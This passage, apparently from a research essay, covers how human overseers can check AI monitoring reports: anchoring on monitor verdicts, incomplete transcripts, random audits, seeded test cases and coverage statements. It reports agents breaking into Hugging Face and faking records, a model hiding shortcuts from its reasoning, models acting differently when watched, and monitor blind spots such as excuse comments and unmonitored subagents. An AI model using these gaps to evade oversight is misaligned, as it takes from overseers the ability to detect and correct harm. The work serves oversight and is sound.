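The innocent explanation is harder to get right. It may protect a harmless agent from unfair suspicion. But when Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers, people tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was correct. With this help, people did 17.4 percentage points better on questions the AI answered correctly, but not significantly better on those it got wrong. An innocent explanation at the top of a report could therefore lead the overseer to close a harmful case, while one at the end may have little effect.

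The innocent explanation may also be the agent's own excuse. An agent that expects the monitor to include such an explanation could write a convincing comment for the monitor to copy. The monitor should include one only if something other than the agent's comments supports it, and should say what would disprove it. In this case, a record of the agent copying anything else from the backup would disprove it.

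The confidence figure is the weakest part. On the deception tasks used by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The fact-checker's scores were fairly accurate, but showing them with its verdict still led to over-reliance. Expressing uncertainty in words may work better than using numbers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. Unless a company has checked the monitor's figures against the outcomes of similar cases, the company should have the monitor list what it hasn't checked instead of giving a figure like "5%".

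For a few serious cases, the monitor could withhold its assessment until the overseer has recorded their own. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to stop people from anchoring on the AI's view. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work in which over-reliance fell when people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice. The delay would also preserve a strength of human reviewers. In one of the deception tasks, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. If overseers see the monitor's assessment first, they may stop looking for the signs it tends to miss.

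Nobody seems to have tested the four parts together with people who oversee agents. A company could give some overseers this kind of report and others a plain verdict on the same cases. The test would need to include both false alarms and problems the monitor missed, and score each group separately. If the monitor is right about most cases, a format that merely makes people agree with the monitor will look like an improvement.

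## How can an overseer find out what the reports are missing?

If an overseer's morning queue contains nothing about the database job, the overseer can't tell from the queue whether the agent behaved perfectly or the monitoring failed. The monitor may have mistaken step 231 for a routine part of the move, or never received the transcript. A later filter may have discarded the monitor's flag. Or the transcript may contain no trace of the credential, in which case even a perfect monitor would have had nothing to report.

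Each of these failures needs a different check:

| Why the overseer heard nothing | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The monitor didn't notice | A person, or a different kind of model, reads transcripts that the monitor didn't flag |
| A filter removed the flag | A person reads a sample of the discarded flags |
| The agent's record didn't contain it | Someone compares the transcript with a record the agent can't edit, such as the backup server's access log |

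An overseer can't find an action missing from the transcript by rereading it, or learn from the access log that a filter keeps discarding accurate flags.

### When the agent's record is incomplete

Transcripts can have large gaps. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two independent AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Some of the agents' working environments had reset, and some runs had ended early. Faked records of commands and their results also affected about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. Both figures come from one extreme incident and may be far too high for ordinary work.

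A transcript can also record every action but leave out the agent's reasoning, which monitors rely on heavily. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which monitors' average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% when they could read the agents' reasoning.

Training can teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

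Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

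This was a small run and wasn't used to train any model that Google released. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Other companies have made similar mistakes. Anthropic found that a technical error had let the content of a model's reasoning affect its rewards in 8% of training episodes.

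Models may also start writing down less of their reasoning without any such accident. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models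 do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI bases this conclusion on the same two abilities, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains, which it calls imperfect proxies.

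Monitors can't ignore the reasoning and read only the actions. In one of AISI's simulated tests, where the monitor read only the actions, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out of its restricted environment without an alert in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The conditions were harsh, since the test used the weakest of the simulated environments and the model's safeguards were switched off. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs.

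For these reasons, "the agent gave no sign of wanting the records" is weaker evidence than it used to be. A monitor should report separately what it found in the agent's commands, in its reasoning and in outside logs, so that the overseer knows which of these the monitor checked. For step 231, it might write "The agent gave no reason for opening the backup. The server's log shows no large download." The second sentence should reassure the overseer much more than the first.

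### What a random audit can show

The most direct way to look for missed cases is a random audit, which extends the earlier idea of reserving some reviews for randomly chosen cases. The company should choose these cases after the jobs have finished, because models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored.

Suppose reviewers read 300 unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong. If a share $p$ of all unflagged transcripts were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its unflagged transcripts are harmful.

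This result is much weaker than it sounds. In the earlier invented example, about 99,000 transcripts a day go unflagged, and 1% of those is 990. So the audit can't rule out that the monitor misses hundreds of harmful transcripts a day while catching only nine.

In the example, one harmful transcript a day goes unflagged. An audit of 300 unflagged transcripts has about a 0.3% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read 95% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 94,000. Even to show that fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged transcripts is harmful, they would need to read about 30,000 and find no harmful ones. Reading 80 a day, one person would need about a year and a half of working days.

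The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it. In the 36-person study, programmers fixed only 39% of silent defects. If reviewers recognise the same share of harmful transcripts, finding no harm in 300 transcripts shows only that fewer than about 2.6% are harmful.

Random audits are much better at finding common problems than rare disasters. If agents leave an important action out of 5% of their final messages, a random sample of 300 transcripts will contain about 15 examples. If a tenth of all transcripts have gaps, comparing a random sample of 300 with server logs will almost certainly reveal the problem.

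As with the reserved places in the queue, the overseer is more likely to find a harmful case by sampling from the flags that the ranking passed over. If one of the 929 flags that the overseer has no time to read is harmful, a random sample of 300 has about a 32% chance of including it. This checks only the filters and the ranking, since the sample can't include a case that the monitor never flagged.

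### Test cases with a known answer

Truly harmful transcripts are very rare, so companies construct transcripts with known harmful behaviour to test whether their monitoring systems catch it. These are called seeded test cases. If a company seeds 50 cases, it knows that all 50 should reach an overseer and can count the ones that don't.

Other industries do this with people as well as machines. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto the X-ray screens of airport staff while they work. Clinical laboratories have to process samples with known results alongside patient samples, without being told the results.

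Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose a similar measure for AI companies: the share of seeded flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They know of no published test that includes the reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

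Results from seeded cases depend heavily on how the cases were made. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), an AISI study, tested a retired OpenAI monitor on harmful transcripts prepared in different ways. The monitor missed at most 0.5% of the standard cases but 23% of the better-prepared ones (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*). A company could truthfully publish either figure, so it should also publish how it made the cases.

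An overseer can make seeded cases more realistic by starting from real work. Apollo Research has put failures of varying severity into real agents' transcripts to test automatic checks at Anthropic and OpenAI. For the database job, a company could take the transcript of a real move in which the owner had approved the use of a backup, and remove only the approval. A monitor that flags both the original and the altered transcript probably reacts to any use of a backup, while one that flags only the altered transcript has detected the missing approval.

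Even realistic seeded cases cover only harms that people have thought of. Their transcripts also contain evidence of the harm, so they can't show how often real transcripts lack it. To test that, the company needs to have an agent perform known actions in a safe environment, then check whether the transcript records all of them.

Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate how well the system works, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. Rare and varied test cases would arouse less suspicion. The review software should reveal each test case as soon as the overseer decides, before they wake a colleague or change a working credential. This feedback may also help the overseer, as it helped the volunteers who searched images for tools.

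### Why a high flag rate isn't enough

Much of what companies publish about seeded cases concerns only the monitor. GovAI made five recommendations in 2026 that would cover the whole process. The right-hand column applies them to an invented company that seeds 50 harmful transcripts:

| GovAI's recommendation | What the company might report |
|---|---|
| Publish the share of agents' output that it monitors, for each type of use | All coding work, but none of the security tests |
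| Publish the share of seeded cases that reach human review | 30 of 50 |
| Publish the share of those that reviewers escalate | 20 of 30 |
| Publish the time between an attack and its detection | Half within an hour, the slowest after six days |
| Make seeded cases resemble real attacks | 25 based on real transcripts, 25 written from scratch |

Suppose the company's monitor flagged 45 of the 50 harmful cases, the filters discarded 15 of those, and reviewers escalated 20 of the remaining 30. The company could advertise a flag rate of 90%, although its reviewers escalated only 40% of the cases. If the company improved the monitor until it flagged all 50, and the later stages passed on the same share of cases as before, reviewers would escalate about 22. If the company instead stopped the filters from discarding any harmful cases, reviewers would escalate 30.

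The difference also affects what an overseer can conclude from silence. If harmful transcripts have a 60% chance of reaching the overseer, not 90%, an unreported transcript is about four times as likely to be harmful. (Fifty cases give only a rough estimate, too. If reviewers escalate 20 of them, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%.)

Filters may lose a larger share in practice. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. Filters that chose at random would give each harmful transcript only a 0.05% chance of reaching a person, even if the monitors flagged all of them. The filters must do far better than that, but outsiders can't tell from the flag rate how much better. Anthropic also occasionally updates its filters without evaluating the effect, according to Charnock and colleagues.

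OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only obvious cases, because the monitor could catch all of those and still miss every subtle one.

GovAI's recommendation on time should arguably go further. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The time to detection alone would make this incident look well handled, because it leaves out that delay. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the time from the action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the response.

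### Reports that state their own coverage

Overseers need some of this information too. A daily report could begin with a statement of its coverage, meaning how much the monitor read, what the filters removed and what nobody could check:

> The job scheduler recorded 101,000 agent jobs on Tuesday. The monitor received and read 100,000 transcripts, and 2,000 of those have gaps. The 1,000 jobs without transcripts were all security tests. The monitor flagged 1,009 transcripts, of which 80 are in this queue and no human has read the other 929. In last month's test, 30 of 50 harmful cases reached an overseer.

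The total comes from the job scheduler because a count of transcripts would miss jobs that left none. If the report gave only the percentage of received transcripts that the monitor had read, 100% would look like complete coverage.

Even an accurate percentage can hide the most dangerous gap. OpenAI's 99.9% figure for coding traffic, for example, left out the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The statement should therefore name the kinds of work it leaves out, especially those where agents have powerful access or weak safeguards.

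A company can state only the gaps it knows about. METR found others when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring missed every call to a subagent, an agent that another agent launches to do part of its job. If the agent moving the database had left the backup to a subagent, the monitor wouldn't have seen the backup being opened, and the gap wouldn't have been in the coverage statement.

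Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies let independent evaluators do this kind of work continuously, with access similar to an employee's, and that the evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that the evaluators test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect a rogue agent, and are trustworthy.

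Nobody seems to have tested whether coverage statements help overseers. The fault tree experiments give some reason to doubt it, because people who knew a list was incomplete still underestimated what it left out. Overseers will probably also stop reading a paragraph that looks the same every morning. The report could give the full figures once a week and otherwise mention only changes, such as "No transcripts have arrived from the billing agents since 2 p.m.," which someone can investigate straight away.

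The statement should also include the backlog. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags from a single incident would take years to clear at 50 a week. People would surely work faster in an emergency, but an overseer who knows that thousands of flags are waiting won't take a short queue to mean that little happened that week.

### A test of the reports themselves

A monitor could pass every seeded case to the overseer and still describe them so badly that the overseer dismisses them. To find out whether the reports lead to good decisions, a company could compare the decisions of people who read the reports with those of people who read the full transcripts.

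Suppose the company has 16 overseers and 60 cases with known answers, 20 harmful and 40 harmless. The harmless ones should include awkward cases, such as an agent that opened a backup with the owner's permission. Eight overseers judge 30 of the cases from the monitor's reports and the other 30 from the transcripts, and the other eight overseers do the reverse. This way, nobody sees the same case twice, and the company can compare both formats on every case. Schmeidler and Kirchner used a similar arrangement for their two television programmes.

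The cases must include some that the monitor missed. For those, the overseer gets whatever they would normally get, even if it is only "Database move completed".

For each case, the overseer chooses from a fixed list of responses, such as closing the case, changing the credential or calling the backup's owner. The company counts missed harm and needless interventions separately, because a report that makes overseers more suspicious reduces missed harm but increases needless interventions. It also records how long each overseer takes. Overseers rate their confidence before they learn the answer, and the company analyses these ratings separately.

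Comparing the two groups on each harmful case helps to locate the problem:

| | Transcript readers recognise the harm | Transcript readers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Report readers recognise it** | The report kept what mattered | The report made the harm easier to see |
| **Report readers miss it** | The report left out or obscured something | The transcript may lack the evidence, or the case may need a specialist |

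Transcript readers need enough time for this to work. At ten seconds a step, the 412-step database job takes more than an hour to read, so 30 transcripts of that length would take each overseer most of a working week. The company could use shorter jobs, or give some transcript readers only as many minutes as the report readers. The second option would instead test whether a report is better than spending the same time reading the transcript.

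The design gives 160 decisions about harmful cases in each format. If the decisions were independent, that would be roughly enough to detect an improvement from 60% to 75% four times out of five. They aren't independent, because each person judges many cases and some people are better at it than others, so the company would need more overseers or could reliably detect only larger differences.

The test will make overseers look better than they are, because a third of its cases are harmful, compared with about 0.9% of flags in the earlier example, and people search more carefully when they expect to find something. With a realistic share, the test would need more than 2,000 cases to include 20 harmful ones, which is impractical when people have to read full transcripts. A company could use the test to choose between formats, then place a few seeded cases in the normal queue to estimate how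 many harmful cases its overseers miss in normal work.

Researchers have already carried out parts of this test. Schmeidler and Kirchner measured what people learned separately from how satisfied they felt. The 36-person programming study recorded errors, time and confidence, but did not give participants reports from a monitor. Jain and colleagues showed people different parts of an AI fact-checker's work and scored their decisions against known answers, but the task was fact-checking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared several summaries of agents' work with one another, but not with the full record read under the same conditions.

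Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the decisions human overseers make from a monitor's reports with those they make from full transcripts. The closest is by Nagarajan and colleagues, who compared short records with full transcripts, but all their readers were AI models. The question-answering checks for summaries also use models as readers. OpenAI and Anthropic already make harmful transcripts to test their monitors, so they could start by giving the same transcripts to their reviewers, some in full and some as reports.
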